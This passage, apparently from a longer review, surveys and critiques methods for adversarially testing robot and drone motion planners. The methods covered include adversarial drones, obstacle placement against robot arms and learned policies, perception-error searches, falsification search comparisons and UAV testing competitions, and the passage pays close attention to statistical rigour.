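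To distinguish planner failures from infeasible tasks, a tester would have to check each failed step with a slower, more thorough planner. Vemprala and Kapoor report no such check, so the table may include infeasible tasks, such as those where the adversary closed a gap between two obstacles.

A failure rate per flight also makes a planner look worse than a failure rate per plan, because the target replans at every step and one bad plan can be enough for a crash. As a rough illustration, suppose a crossing takes 50 plans, each with the same independent chance of causing a collision. A 4.5% chance per plan would then produce a 90% failure rate per flight, and a 1.3% chance would produce the 47% that Loco reached in the conservative setting. So a planner that fails in nine flights out of ten may still solve the great majority of its planning problems. A drone that brakes whenever a new plan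 is unsafe might also survive many of its bad plans.

Vemprala and Kapoor go further and blame iterative optimisation in general rather than these two planners in particular. The similar results for three solvers partly support this, since a fault in one solver can't explain all the failures. But they didn't attack any planner that works differently. If a sampling-based or reactive planner hit the same obstacles under the same conditions, iteration would not be the cause.

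The simulation also tracks only positions, ignoring orientation, and doesn't give either robot the dynamics of a quadrotor. This could bias the results in either direction. A real target can't turn as sharply as a simulated point, which makes a late swerve more dangerous. But a real adversary has the same limitation and would struggle to switch sides each time the target does.

The formula depends less on the adversary's perfect knowledge than a surrogate model would. It uses only the target's movement, and the adversary needs the map only to avoid crashing, so a drone with its own obstacle avoidance might manage without a complete map. Estimating the target's turning rate from another moving drone would be harder.

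The comparison with random movement still holds despite these objections. In simulation, with accurate tracking, a robot following one short formula can make drones using two established planners crash far more often than a robot moving at random does. That is enough reason for developers to include such a robot in their tests. The percentages depend on these maps, weights and simplifications, so they don't predict how often a real drone would crash.

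### Planners since 2021

Vemprala and Kapoor first released their paper in October 2020, revised it in June 2021 and presented it at that year's International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The planners are older, with Loco dating from 2016 and Fast from 2019. There appears to be no published replication and no test of the formula on a newer planner. Szvoren and colleagues summarise the result in their review of earlier attacks, but their own experiments concern A*.

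Fast is still a common point of comparison. *Flying on Point Clouds with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists Fast and EGO-Planner among the most widely used open-source systems for navigating unknown surroundings. *MMH-Planner* (2026) describes Fast as prone to long detours and getting stuck in local optima. That description fits Vemprala and Kapoor's explanation of the collisions, although it concerns flights without an adversary.

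Fast's successors still optimise trajectories, but they change some parts that matter for the attack. EGO-Planner works directly on a map of occupied cells instead of a distance field, which shortens the delay before each decision. Its second version replaces the B-spline with another representation of the trajectory. The condition number depends on that representation, so an obstacle position that slows Fast may have little effect on the second version, and other positions may affect it more.

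The way EGO-Planner avoids obstacles may also make it more vulnerable to the formula. According to *MMH-Planner*, it prioritizes returning to its original path after each obstacle, so its trajectory swings back and forth around that path. An adversary that always moves to the side the target is turning to would meet it on every return. A developer could check this prediction in a simulator.

Public testing of drone planners has mostly taken a different approach. Shrinah and colleagues describe a competition, held since 2024, in which entrants generate tests for PX4-Avoidance. Entrants place non-overlapping boxes inside an area of 70 by 40 metres, and the organisers score the tests by how close the drone comes to a box and how varied the tests are. The boxes don't move, so the results don't show how a planner would cope with a moving adversary. Tang and colleagues, whose attack on robot arms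 also uses fixed boxes, leave changing surroundings to future work.

The closest later test of moving adversaries is *RSFuzz* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which sends an attack drone towards a swarm of cooperating drones to disturb them without touching them. It scores how well the swarm keeps its distance from obstacles, stays within speed limits, maintains its spacing and progresses towards the goal. It then samples possible positions for the attack drone and looks for those that lower this score. It also identifies the drone with the most influence on the rest of the swarm and aims the attack there.

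The tool caused failures in three swarm algorithms in simulation, and Zhou, Zhang and colleagues confirmed some of them with small Crazyflie drones. Interference without contact can therefore work on physical drones. This doesn't show that Vemprala and Kapoor's formula would also work on them, because this adversary knows the swarm's mission and control algorithm, and the drones it targets also react to one another.

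Newer single-drone planners have been tested with moving obstacles, but not hostile ones. In a simulation from *CORB-Planner* (2025), a drone set to fly at four metres a second crossed an area where nine pedestrians walked at up to one metre a second. It avoided all of them in 20 trials, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. When the planner finds no path, the drone hovers until one reappears, which Vemprala and Kapoor's constant-speed target could not do. Pedestrians eventually move out of the way, but an adversary as fast as the drone could stay in front of it and keep it from reaching its goal, even if the drone avoided every collision.

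## Searches that do not fit a statistical model

Vemprala and Kapoor need no surrogate model because they do not search. They compute one position from a formula and never check whether another would do more harm. A tester can compare many configurations without a surrogate model if something else keeps the number of trials manageable. Szvoren and colleagues try only positions on the robot's planned path, and Sadeghi and colleagues halve the remaining range with each trial. In *Characterizing Physical Adversarial Attacks on Robot Motion Planners*, Wu, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024) accept having to run the planner many times. Tang and colleagues never run the planner, because they work from the shape of a robot arm.

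### Trying every step of the path

Exhaustive search suits A*, which is fast and always gives the same answer to the same problem. The adversary in Szvoren and colleagues' study has the map, the start and the goal, so it can compute the path the robot will take. At each step of that path, it places an obstacle of fixed size, reruns A*, records the length of the new path and removes the obstacle. It then adds an obstacle to the robot's cost map at the step that gave the longest path.

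The search runs A* once per step, so a path of 400 steps, at 20 milliseconds a run, would take eight seconds. To avoid delaying the start, Szvoren and colleagues run the search while the robot is driving. At half a metre a second, the robot would cover four metres before the search finished, and an obstacle on that stretch would come too late.

In simulation, a small wheeled robot started in the middle of a warehouse and drove to each of 23 goals, three times with the attack and three times without. The attack delayed it by 17.8 seconds on average, or 36%. In 91.3% of cases, which would be 63 of the 69 attacked runs, the obstacle was in place before the robot arrived. The search mostly chose narrow passages and corners for the obstacle.

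Szvoren and colleagues then tried the attack on a four-legged Unitree Go1 in three small courses, again with three runs per condition:

| Course | Mean delay | Mean delay as a share of the normal time |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.1% |
| Turn | 0.23 s | 1.8% |
| T-shaped wall | 1.57 s | 9.7% |
| Average of the three | 3.95 s | 32.5% |

The paper's abstract calls the delays on the real robot "even more pronounced" than in simulation, but the average percentage delay is slightly lower. The tunnel accounts for 85% of the total delay. In the turn, the robot lost less than a quarter of a second on a trip of about 13 seconds, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation with only three runs. The reported success rate is still 100% on all three courses, so it does not indicate how large the delays were.

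Szvoren and colleagues conclude that the effect depends heavily on the layout. The search may reveal more about the map than about the planner, since A* still finds the best remaining route. A warehouse operator could run the same search on their own map, before any robot moves, to find the aisles where a fallen box would cause the longest delays.

The search tries every step, but it can miss the most harmful position because it only considers obstacles centred on the original path. An obstacle centred slightly to one side might block both the path and the neighbouring passage the robot would have used instead.

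The search also measures every new path from the start, as if the robot had planned around the obstacle before setting off. Suppose two routes leave the start in different directions, one 20 metres long and the other 24. The search calculates that an obstacle near the end of the shorter route adds 4 metres. But if the obstacle appears after the robot has gone 10 metres, the robot has to return to the start and take the other route, travelling 10 + 10 + 24 = 44 metres in total. The detour is then 24 metres, six times the predicted length, and a different obstacle position might have caused an even longer one.

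Adding obstacles makes the search much slower. Two obstacles on a path of 400 steps give 79,800 pairs, which would take about 27 minutes to test at 20 milliseconds each. Those pairs also leave out the detour around the first obstacle, an obvious place for the second. The method also relies on A* giving the same result every time. A sampling-based planner would need many runs at each step to separate the effect of the obstacle from chance.

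### Hiding a vehicle for as short a time as possible

Sadeghi and colleagues search for the smallest perception error that makes a driving planner break a rule. A test run has a true scene y, which records where every vehicle really was, and a perceived scene ŷ, which is what the planner received. A perception score m(ŷ, y) equals 1 if the two agree and falls as the errors grow. A second number, r, becomes negative when the car breaks the rule. For a collision rule, r could be based on the car's smallest distance from another vehicle. The task is to

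maximise m(ŷ, y) subject to r < 0.

The method starts with a large error that causes a collision, then shrinks it. Starting from a perfect scene and adding small errors wouldn't work, because the planner tolerates most of them and the results would not show which way to search. The idea comes from the Boundary Attack on image classifiers, which starts with a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

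The search has three stages:

1. Remove one vehicle from the planner's input for the whole run, and repeat this for each vehicle in turn. Keep the vehicles whose removal causes a collision.
2. For each of those, shorten the gap by bisection. First find the latest moment at which the gap can start, then the earliest moment at which it can end, so that the car still collides.
3. Restore a random part of the missing detections, with small errors in position and orientation. Keep the change if the score rises and the car still collides, then repeat.

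Bisection reduces the number of simulations needed in the second stage. If a run has 100 time steps, a vehicle could be missing for any of 5,050 unbroken stretches, but bisection needs only about seven runs to find the start of the gap and seven more to find its end. The third stage also saves simulations, because the perception score depends only on the two scenes. The method can score many random changes against the previous run and simulate only one that would raise the score.

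Sadeghi and colleagues applied the method to two planners in the CARLA driving simulator. In three separate tasks, an optimisation-based planner had to overtake a parked vehicle with another car approaching in the opposite lane, turn left at a T-junction across oncoming traffic, and turn right into the nearer lane. A simpler planner, which follows a path and adjusts its speed to the car in front, had to follow a car driving at constant speed and, in a second task, a car that overtook a stationary one. The search found harmful errors for both planners that still scored highly on standard measures of perception quality. A developer who accepts or rejects a perception system on its average score could therefore miss them.

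These planners and detectors date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are mainly of interest for the method. To avoid an artificially fragile system, Sadeghi and colleagues modelled the typical errors of BEVFusion, then a leading detector that combines cameras with laser scanning, and tuned the rest of the system to cope with them.

The tracker links detections over time and drops a vehicle only after one second without a new detection, so a brief gap changes little for a vehicle it is already tracking. Sadeghi and colleagues accounted for this in a second version of the perception score, which penalises the longest unbroken run of missed detections. Under this version, ten scattered misses count as a smaller error than ten in a row, so the choice of score partly determines which failure the search returns.

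Bisection works only if a longer gap is always at least as harmful as a shorter one contained in it. This is plausible but not certain, because a vehicle that reappears halfway through a manoeuvre might make the planner brake in the wrong place, while one that stays hidden might cause no collision.

The search can also miss a shorter gap because it sets the start of the gap before the end. Suppose the car collides if the oncoming vehicle is missing from second 2 to second 3, when the car decides to pull out, and also if the vehicle is missing from second 5 to second 8. Bisection moves the start of the gap as late as possible, to second 5, and then finds the end at second 8. The resulting gap lasts three seconds, although one second would have been enough. The random stage can't correct this because it only restores detections inside that gap. A tester could repeat the search, finding the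 end of the gap first, and compare the two results.

The method also needs a repeatable simulator. Sadeghi and colleagues assume the other vehicles behave the same way every time, and in several scenarios those vehicles drive at constant speed. A human driver might brake for a car that pulls out in front, so some of the collisions might not have happened on a road. The errors can hide, shift or rotate a vehicle but can't add one, so the search can't find a needless stop for a car that isn't there. The same three stages would work if the errors could also add vehicles.

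### Running the planner on every candidate

The two methods described so far are efficient because a path or a gap in time is one-dimensional. Boxes around a robot arm can be placed anywhere in three dimensions, and the arm's planner may return a different result on each run. Wu and colleagues deal with this by querying the planner repeatedly while they adjust the surroundings.

They call an attack that leaves the planner without a path a planner-failure attack, and one that relies on an obstacle hidden from the sensors a blind-spot attack. In a blind-spot attack, for example, a camera might face a table on which a tall box hides a short post. The planner's map shows free space where the post stands, so the planner returns a path that is clear on the map, and the arm reaches round the box and hits the post.

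This collision happens because the planner treats unseen space as empty. A better path search wouldn't prevent it, because the path was correct for the map. If the planner treats unseen space as occupied instead, the arm avoids the post but can no longer reach anything behind the tall box. The adversary could then leave out the post and still make the planner fail. Protecting a planner against a blind-spot attack can therefore make a planner-failure attack easier.

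According to the abstract from a King's College London research group, the attacks made the planner fail 95% of the time and collide 90% of the time on problems from an existing planner benchmark generator, and successful attacks needed only subtle changes to the surroundings. These rates are for problems under attack, so they are evidence that harmful changes are easy to find with query access, but they don't measure how often such arrangements would occur by accident.

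Tang and colleagues reran the planner-failure attack as a baseline for their own attack, and they describe roughly how it searches. The attack proposes obstacle positions, queries the planner and uses the results to improve the positions. It tests them with an RRT-based planner, and counts a plan as successful only if the gripper reaches an exact pose, rather than any pose from which it could grasp the object.

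The search took about 1,225 seconds (20 minutes) for each new task on the test computer. RRT usually returned a path within about half a second when one was easy to find, and had a limit of five seconds. If nearly all of the search time went into planning, the search ran the planner between about 245 and 2,450 times. With PRM* instead of RRT, the search took 3,978 seconds. PRM* takes longer per query because it keeps improving its path until time runs out.

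Many of these runs are necessary because the planner is random. If a search runs the planner 20 times for each arrangement, its estimate of a true 50% failure rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. The search then can't reliably distinguish an arrangement that causes failure 50% of the time from one that causes it 60% of the time. The search also slows down as it finds more failures, because each failure can use up the whole time limit.

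### Does the adversary need to know the planner?

Wu and colleagues also analysed how well their attacks transfer to other planners. Tang and colleagues' experiments measure this, although their paper doesn't discuss the results in terms of transfer. They placed obstacles with Wu and colleagues' method, which queries RRT, and tested them on two other sampling-based planners, PRM* and BKPIECE. They then adapted the method to query the planner under attack. The table gives each planner's success rate with five boxes, from 500 runs per entry.

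| Scene and planner | Random boxes | Boxes chosen by querying RRT | Boxes chosen by querying this planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1, PRM* | 82.2% | 75.2% | 71.2% |
| Scene 1, BKPIECE | 79.4% | 52.8% | 51.0% |
| Scene 2, PRM* | 74.6% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Scene 2, BKPIECE | 73.2% | 39.8% | 37.4% |
| Scene 3, PRM* | 99.0% | 59.6% | 57.4% |
| Scene 3, BKPIECE | 93.4% | 41.6% | 39.5% |

Querying the planner the arm actually uses lowered that planner's success rate by only 1.4 to 4 percentage points more than querying RRT did. Most of the six differences are too small to distinguish from chance individually, though all are in the same direction. The attack is therefore only slightly weaker when the adversary wrongly assumes the arm uses RRT. The comparison covers only sampling-based planners, so it doesn't show that the same boxes would defeat an optimisation-based planner, which can get stuck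 for different reasons.

The figures also cast doubt on one explanation Tang and colleagues suggest, which is that a search that queries a planner often overfits to that planner's way of sampling and so leaves other routes open. Such overfitting should make the boxes much less effective against a different planner, but they were almost as effective. The search may instead have stopped at a mediocre arrangement because its scores were noisy.

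In the rerun, the planners failed in 25% to 60% of runs with five boxes, compared with 95% in Wu and colleagues' own tests. The results may differ because Tang and colleagues accept any gripper pose within a goal region, which gives the planner more ways to succeed, and allow only boxes with five-centimetre edges. With 9 to 18 boxes, depending on the scene and planner, the same method stopped every planner.

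### Blocking the space an arm uses most

Tang and colleagues' method is based on the idea that all planners for the same arm have to move the same body through the same space, so well-placed boxes should hinder any of them.

The method first builds what Tang and colleagues call an occupancy heatmap, a map of how heavily the arm uses each part of its surroundings. They divide the space into two-centimetre cubes and draw 15,000 random postures in which the arm doesn't collide with itself or anything in the scene. For each posture, they add a weight to every cube the arm would fill. The weight is the product of two scores, both between 0 and 1.

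The first score is high if the arm can easily move its gripper in every direction from that posture. It equals μ/(μ + 0.01), where μ is manipulability, a standard measure of this freedom. With μ = 0.05, a typical low value on the successful paths in their tests, the score is 0.83. With μ = 0.01, it is 0.5. The second score is the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by a safety margin, capped at 1. If the margin is ten centimetres, a posture four centimetres from the nearest obstacle scores 0.4. With a manipulability of 0.05, this posture adds 0.83 × 0.4 = 0.33 to each cube it fills, while the same posture in open space would add 0.83.

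The second stage places the boxes, which must lie within 30 centimetres of the line between the gripper's starting position and the goal region. The method puts the first box where it covers the largest total weight in the heatmap. For the next one, it counts only the weight that the first box doesn't already cover. If box A covers 100 units, box B covers 95 but shares 60 of them with A, and box C covers 50 and shares none, the method chooses A first and then C, which adds 50, rather than B, which adds 35.

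This step-by-step method is called greedy because it never changes an earlier box. It is fast, and a well-known result guarantees a minimum for the weight it covers. Suppose the best five boxes cover a total weight W. At any stage, adding all five to the boxes already placed would bring the total to at least W, so at least one of the five must close a fifth or more of the gap between the current total and W. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After five steps, the gap is at most 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of W, so the greedy boxes cover at least 67% of W. For any number of boxes, the greedy method covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the weight that the best set of the same size covers.

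The guarantee applies to the weight covered in the heatmap, not to how often a planner fails. The standard proof also assumes that the search can put the boxes anywhere, in any combination, so it doesn't cover Tang and colleagues' requirement that the centres of any two boxes be at least five centimetres apart.

Blocking the most heavily used space can still leave a route open. Tang and colleagues call the heavily weighted regions bottlenecks, but a true bottleneck, such as a slot between two shelves that every path must go through, may get a low weight. Few random postures fit into it, and those that do are close to an obstacle. The method might then put its boxes in open space, where the arm can go round them, and leave the slot free. Tang and colleagues argue that blocking open space pushes the arm into narrow passages where planning is harder. This seems reasonable for a table with scattered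 objects, but would need a separate test for shelves or cabinets.

### Results with one, three and five boxes

Tang and colleagues tested a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints, on three tabletop scenes. Averaged over the nine combinations of these scenes with RRT, PRM* and BKPIECE, at 500 runs each, the success rates were:

| Placement | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86% | 85% | 85% |
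| Wu and colleagues' method | 83% | 72% | 53% |
| Tang and colleagues' method | 74% | 46% | 0% |

Randomly placed boxes had almost no effect. Stopping a planner completely took between 39 and 93 of them, compared with four or five boxes placed using the heatmap. A tester who scatters a few objects at random and sees no change has therefore learned little about the worst case.

A single box placed using the heatmap often reduced a planner's success rate little more than a randomly placed one. In the first scene, PRM* succeeded 80.6% of the time with the heatmap-placed box and 81.0% with the random one. Three boxes placed by the method also had an uneven effect, with success rates ranging from 22% to 65%. Tang and colleagues don't report how often the planners succeeded with no added boxes, so the results for random placement are the closest to a baseline.

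The boxes also affected the plans that succeeded. Against BKPIECE in the third scene, using three boxes instead of one roughly halved those paths' margin from collision and raised the average planning time from 0.5 to 2.1 seconds. An arm with only one second to plan would have trouble even while the planner could still find paths.

All 4,500 runs with five boxes failed, but because of the five-second limit, these failures don't show that no path exists. The boxes fill less than a tenth of the cross-section of the 30-centimetre zone where the method can place them, and the arm can move outside that zone. That much free space doesn't prove that a path exists, though, because the arm is thick and needs room for its elbow as well as its gripper.

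The planning times also seem inconsistent with the failure rates. Tang and colleagues state that they recorded every failure as five seconds. With three boxes in the first scene, RRT failed in 68.2% of runs, so its average time should be at least 0.682 × 5 = 3.4 seconds. The reported average is 3.2 seconds, and several other entries are also too low. Either they calculated the averages differently, or some runs failed before the time limit. This matters because a longer limit could help only with the runs that timed out. A run that ended early may have failed for another reason, such as the planner finding no valid posture at the goal.

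### The cost of the heatmap

Building the heatmap took 1,251 seconds, and placing the boxes for a task took 1.27 seconds. For a single task, the method is slightly slower than Wu and colleagues' search with planner queries, which took 1,225 seconds. For 100 tasks that share one heatmap, it would take about 23 minutes, while their search would take 34 hours.

Tang and colleagues write that a tester can build the heatmap once for each robot and reuse it indefinitely, because it depends on the arm and not on the layout of the scene. But their procedure makes the heatmap depend partly on the layout, because it discards postures that collide with objects and lowers the weight of postures close to them. If the tester moves a shelf, the old heatmap no longer matches the scene. The large saving is therefore safest to assume for many tasks in one scene. For a new scene, the tester should rebuild the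 heatmap, or at least check how much worse the old one performs.

The method is this fast because it uses no feedback from the planner, so it cannot correct a box that turns out to be harmless. A developer with query access could use the heatmap for a first guess and then improve it based on the planner's results, but neither study tried this.

### Learned policies

The heatmap is not specific to any planner, so Tang and colleagues also tested their boxes on two learned policies, OpenVLA and π0.5. Like π₀, these policies control the arm from images and an instruction, without first computing a complete path. The table gives their success rates.

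| Policy | Placement | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Random | 45.6% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| OpenVLA | Wu and colleagues' method, querying RRT | 36.4% | 18.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Tang and colleagues' method | 34.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Random | 58.6% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| π0.5 | Wu and colleagues' method, querying RRT | 51.2% | 42.6% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Tang and colleagues' method | 47.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

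Both policies were already unreliable with one random box, so they had less room to get worse than the planners did. Tang and colleagues' boxes still hurt performance more than the alternatives did, especially when there were three. The team concludes that the policies and the planners share a weakness because both have to move the same arm through the same space.

The policies' zero success rates against Wu and colleagues' method are the most revealing figures in the table. With five boxes placed by that method, RRT still succeeded about 50% of the time in each of the three scenes, so safe paths existed. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether the policies faced similar scenes, but if so, the policies failed at tasks that a standard planner could solve in about half of its attempts. Tang and colleagues' stronger attack provides less evidence of a fault in the policies, because no planner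 found a way past its five boxes and the tasks may have been infeasible.

The boxes may cause failures by changing the camera images as well as by blocking the arm's space. They may hide the object or make the scene look unlike the training data. Unfamiliar images alone can't explain the result, because random boxes also change the images and did far less harm. Hiding the object could still matter, since a box between the gripper and the goal is more likely to cover something important than one off to the side. A tester could separate the effects of blocked space and changed images in simulation by showing the boxes to the camera while letting the arm pass through them.

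The learned policies also failed more dangerously than a planner does. When a planner finds no path, it reports this and the arm stays still. The policies slowed down near the boxes, drifted into contact with them, and then swung back and forth or got stuck. Two systems with a success rate of zero can therefore pose quite different risks to nearby objects and people.

### Five boxes in front of a real arm

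Tang and colleagues finally set up the attack on a real Rokae xMatePro7, a different arm from the one in the simulation. They built a model of the workspace from depth camera images, used it to compute the box positions, and mounted real boxes there. The method may choose positions in mid-air, so the boxes may need mounting. An adversary who can only place objects on a table has fewer positions to choose from.

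With no boxes, the arm reached its goal region smoothly. With one, the planner could still succeed, but only by a tighter, more awkward path. With three or five, it consistently ran out of time and the arm safely stopped. This shows that the boxes can work despite errors in the camera's view of the scene. Tang and colleagues give no success rates and don't say how often they repeated each trial. They describe the outcome as a perfect match with the simulation, but the simulated planners still succeeded with three boxes in roughly a fifth to two thirds of runs, depending on the scene and planner.

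## Choosing a search method and checking its result

A tester can look for harmful configurations with a fixed rule, random sampling, a genetic search, a tree search or Bayesian optimisation. The best choice depends mainly on how long a trial takes and how rare failures are. When the search finds a failure, the tester has to rule out other explanations, such as a blocked route or chance.

### Trials, computing time and reuse

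Random sampling is the natural baseline because the number of trials it needs is easy to calculate. If the planner fails on a share p of all configurations, random sampling needs 1/p trials on average to find a failure, which is 10 trials at p = 10% and 1,000 at p = 0.1%. This number doesn't depend on how many variables describe a configuration. A more sophisticated search is worth the effort only if it needs clearly fewer trials.

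The time per trial varies even more. *Model-Based UAV Test Case Generation* (Shrinah and Bennett, 2025) estimates that 1,000 drone tests take about 100 hours in a full simulator, 1.5 hours in a simplified one and 65 seconds with a neural network that predicts the result. At these rates, the network could screen about 5,500 random configurations in the six minutes that one full simulation takes.

The table gives general expectations for each method.

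| Method | Trials needed | Computing time besides the trials | Many variables | Reuse on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 1/p on average | Almost none | No effect if p stays the same | Nothing to carry over or rebuild |
| Bayesian optimisation | Few, if the score changes smoothly | Grows with the cube of the number of trials | Difficult, unless their effects add up smoothly | Model carries over to similar tasks only |
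| Genetic search | Depends on a good score | Almost none | Possible, including choices such as obstacle type | Old failures can serve as a starting point |
| Tree search | Depends on a good score | Little | Possible, even if the number of obstacles varies | Old failures can serve as a starting point |
| Fixed rule | None, or a few to confirm the result | Almost none | The rule sets most of them | Immediate, where its assumptions hold |

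### A direct comparison on a simulated car

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues compared most of these methods on one problem. Falsification means searching for a run that breaks a requirement. They placed three round obstacles on a winding track and looked for arrangements that made a simulated car crash. A neural network drove the car, so the results apply most directly to learned planners.

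Their own method is a tree search that changes some of the obstacles in one arrangement to make another, and can later branch again from any arrangement it has tried. The car drives exactly as before until its sensor detects a changed obstacle, so the simulator only has to recompute the drive from that moment. The guided versions use a distance-to-failure measure to branch more often from arrangements in which the car came close to failing. Two of them also explore as RRT does, by pulling the tree towards arrangements unlike those already in it.

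The table shows the effort needed to find one crash, averaged over 20 runs with different random seeds. A controller call is one decision by the network, so the number of calls measures how much driving the simulator computed.

| Search | Environments examined | Controller calls |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic search | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 123 | 7,901 |
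| Unguided tree, obstacles redrawn at random | 135 | 7,192 |
| Unguided tree, obstacles shifted | 134 | 6,537 |
| Tree that always branches from the arrangement closest to failure | 116 | 5,503 |
| RRT-style tree, simplified | 96 | 4,703 |
| RRT-style tree, full version | 89 | 4,524 |

The best tree search needed 61% fewer controller calls than random sampling, 55% fewer than the genetic search and 43% fewer than Bayesian optimisation. Most of the reduction relative to random sampling came from examining half as many environments. The tree search also recomputed only part of each drive, which cut the calls per environment from 64 to 51.

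With only twenty runs, though, the averages could differ a lot by chance. For random sampling, the standard deviation of the number of trials before the first failure is about equal to the mean, so the average of 182 has a standard error of about 41. The unguided tree that redraws obstacles averaged 135, although each of its arrangements is as random as an independent draw and it has no obvious reason to need fewer of them. That gap may be due to chance, and the advantage of Bayesian optimisation over random sampling is only slightly larger than that gap. If the runs of the best tree vary in the same way, its lead over random sampling is about two standard errors, which is stronger evidence but not overwhelming.

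The exact average for Bayesian optimisation, 123.14, also cannot be correct for 20 runs, because an average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05. Either the number of runs was different or the figure contains an error. If the average left out runs that never found a crash, the true average would be higher.

The two baselines, a Bayesian search and a genetic search, could probably do better. Elimelech and colleagues left the Bayesian search on the default settings of a software package. They also had to give it the three obstacles as an ordered list, so it treated the same scene as six different configurations. Their genetic search kept only four arrangements in each generation.

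### Competitions with a fixed budget

Competitions that test the drone software PX4-Avoidance by placing boxes as obstacles offer a broader comparison. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) compared six tools and a baseline on six missions, allowing each 200 simulations per mission.

| Tool | Search | Total score | Lowest and highest mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
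| WOGAN-UAV | Generative network | 53.69 | 2.35–14.00 |
| TUMB | Monte Carlo tree search | 52.00 | 0.12–15.59 |
| CAMBA | Mutation of earlier tests | 41.11 | 0–12.92 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Search for varied failures | 21.31 | 0–8.31 |
| AmbieGen | Evolutionary search with an approximate score | 18.47 | 0.86–10.07 |
| Surrealist (baseline) | Greedy search | 9.67 | 0–5.03 |
| TAIiST | Language model | 5.81 | 0–1.67 |

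The tree search scored highest on two missions and almost nothing on a third, so comparing methods on a single mission could have made it look like the best or one of the worst. The top two tools finished 1.7 points apart, with one set of tests per mission each, so a second run might have reversed their order.

The scores also measure more than efficiency. A flight within 25 centimetres of a box earned five points, while a flight between 1 and 1.5 metres away earned one point. The organisers divided the points by the square of the number of boxes, so a test with two boxes counted 2.25 times as much as an equally dangerous test with three. They also gave partial credit for tests they didn't simulate themselves, which favoured tools that submitted many tests.

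The 2024 competition had no random baseline, but a method close to random sampling won in 2025. The winning tool, from *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, draws pairs of boxes at random within a fixed placement rule and doesn't learn from earlier results. It screens the pairs in a simplified simulator and sends only the promising ones to the full simulator. The simplified simulator runs the drone's own planner, so the tool needs a copy of that planner. The screening may have contributed as much to the tool's success as the placement rule did.

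The competition also had few entries. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) reports on two tools and a baseline. Shrinah and Bennett present results for three more tools from a parallel contest.

The 2026 ICST *UAV Testing Competition* calls for tests that are both effective and diverse, but these goals can conflict. Shrinah and colleagues compared four tools under the competition's rules, and one of them, TLQD, ranked last for failures but first for the variety of flight paths. A developer who wants to find many different faults might prefer it to the winner.

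Training the method's neural network took about 270 hours of simulation at six minutes a flight. The method finds critical tests about four times as often as random sampling, so reusing the network on new missions makes up for the training time after roughly 850 further flights. With fewer flights, random sampling would have found more critical tests for the same total simulation time, assuming its rate stays at 10% on those missions.

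A sensible plan is therefore to start with a fixed rule and a batch of random configurations. If several percent of the random trials fail, the tester can study those failures and may not need a more elaborate search. If failures are rarer and each trial takes minutes, Bayesian optimisation is a reasonable choice for one or two obstacles. A tree or genetic search is easier to apply when there are many obstacles or their number varies. None of these comparisons includes a carefully tuned Bayesian search on a conventional motion planner, so this advice is based partly on how the methods work rather than on measured results.

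### Confirming that a safe path exists

The tester should first find out whether the task was feasible, for example by giving the failed problem to a slower, more thorough planner. That planner has to start from the robot's actual state, including its speed. A drone that flies at three metres a second and brakes at three metres a second squared needs 1.5 metres to stop. If a box appears one metre ahead, the map may show a path around it that the drone can't turn sharply enough to follow.

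The tester can also guarantee that a safe path exists by drawing one that the robot can follow, surrounding it with a tube wide enough for the robot and its required clearance, and allowing obstacles only outside the tube. This makes the slow planner unnecessary. But the search then can't find failures with an obstacle inside the tube, so the tester should repeat the search with several paths.

Limiting the obstacles doesn't by itself guarantee that a route exists. The 2024 competition allowed at most four boxes and declared a test invalid if it left the drone no route, for example because of a long wall. Khatiri and colleagues mention checks on the size and location of the boxes but don't explain how they checked that a route remained.

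### Baselines and equal budgets

The next step is to run the same starts and goals without the adversary, which shows how many failures would have happened anyway. A random adversary then shows whether the choice of position matters. It should place obstacles of the same number and size as the attack's in the same zone. A robot that wanders to the far side of the map is too weak a baseline, as Vemprala and Kapoor's trials illustrate.

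As a random baseline, Sadeghi and colleagues drew 100 samples per driving scenario from their statistical model of the detector's typical mistakes. None caused a collision, although their search later found harmful errors in every scenario. But they had tuned the driving system until these samples caused no collisions, so the baseline isn't an independent estimate of the collision rate.

A random baseline also needs the same number of trials as the search. Suppose 1% of all obstacle positions make a planner fail. Then 200 random positions include at least one failure 87% of the time, so a search that finds a failure in 87% of its runs of 200 trials is no better than random sampling. Comparing the search with only one random position would make it look far more effective than it is.

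The count of simulations should include those used to train a model or tune the search. Shrinah and colleagues scored 57.8 on three missions under the 2024 rules, compared with 23.3 for the best entrant. They kept to the limit of 200 simulations per mission, not counting their training flights. The entrants may also have used extra simulations while developing their tools.

### Repeats and the role of chance

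A tester should rerun the failing configuration to check whether the failure recurs, and rerun the search with different random seeds to check whether the method works reliably.

The 2024 entrants were supposed to submit only tests that had failed in their own simulations. Shrinah and colleagues rescored these tests on three of the six missions, using the average clearance over repeated flights. Of the evaluated tests, 30 of 60 from the winning tool, WOGAN-UAV, were still critical, as were 8 of 51 from CAMBA. Some of the others may have broken the competition's rules rather than failed to reproduce the failure.

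Choosing the configuration with the most failures makes this problem worse. Suppose 200 configurations each give a randomised planner a 50% chance of failing on each run. If a tester runs each configuration 20 times, the worst will typically show about 16 failures, or 80%. The tester might then report it as especially harmful, although all 200 are equally harmful. Estimating the chosen configuration's failure rate only from a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

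Even an unbiased failure rate has a sampling error. In the dense map, Vemprala and Kapoor's adversary left Loco with 10 successes in 100 trials. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate q in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

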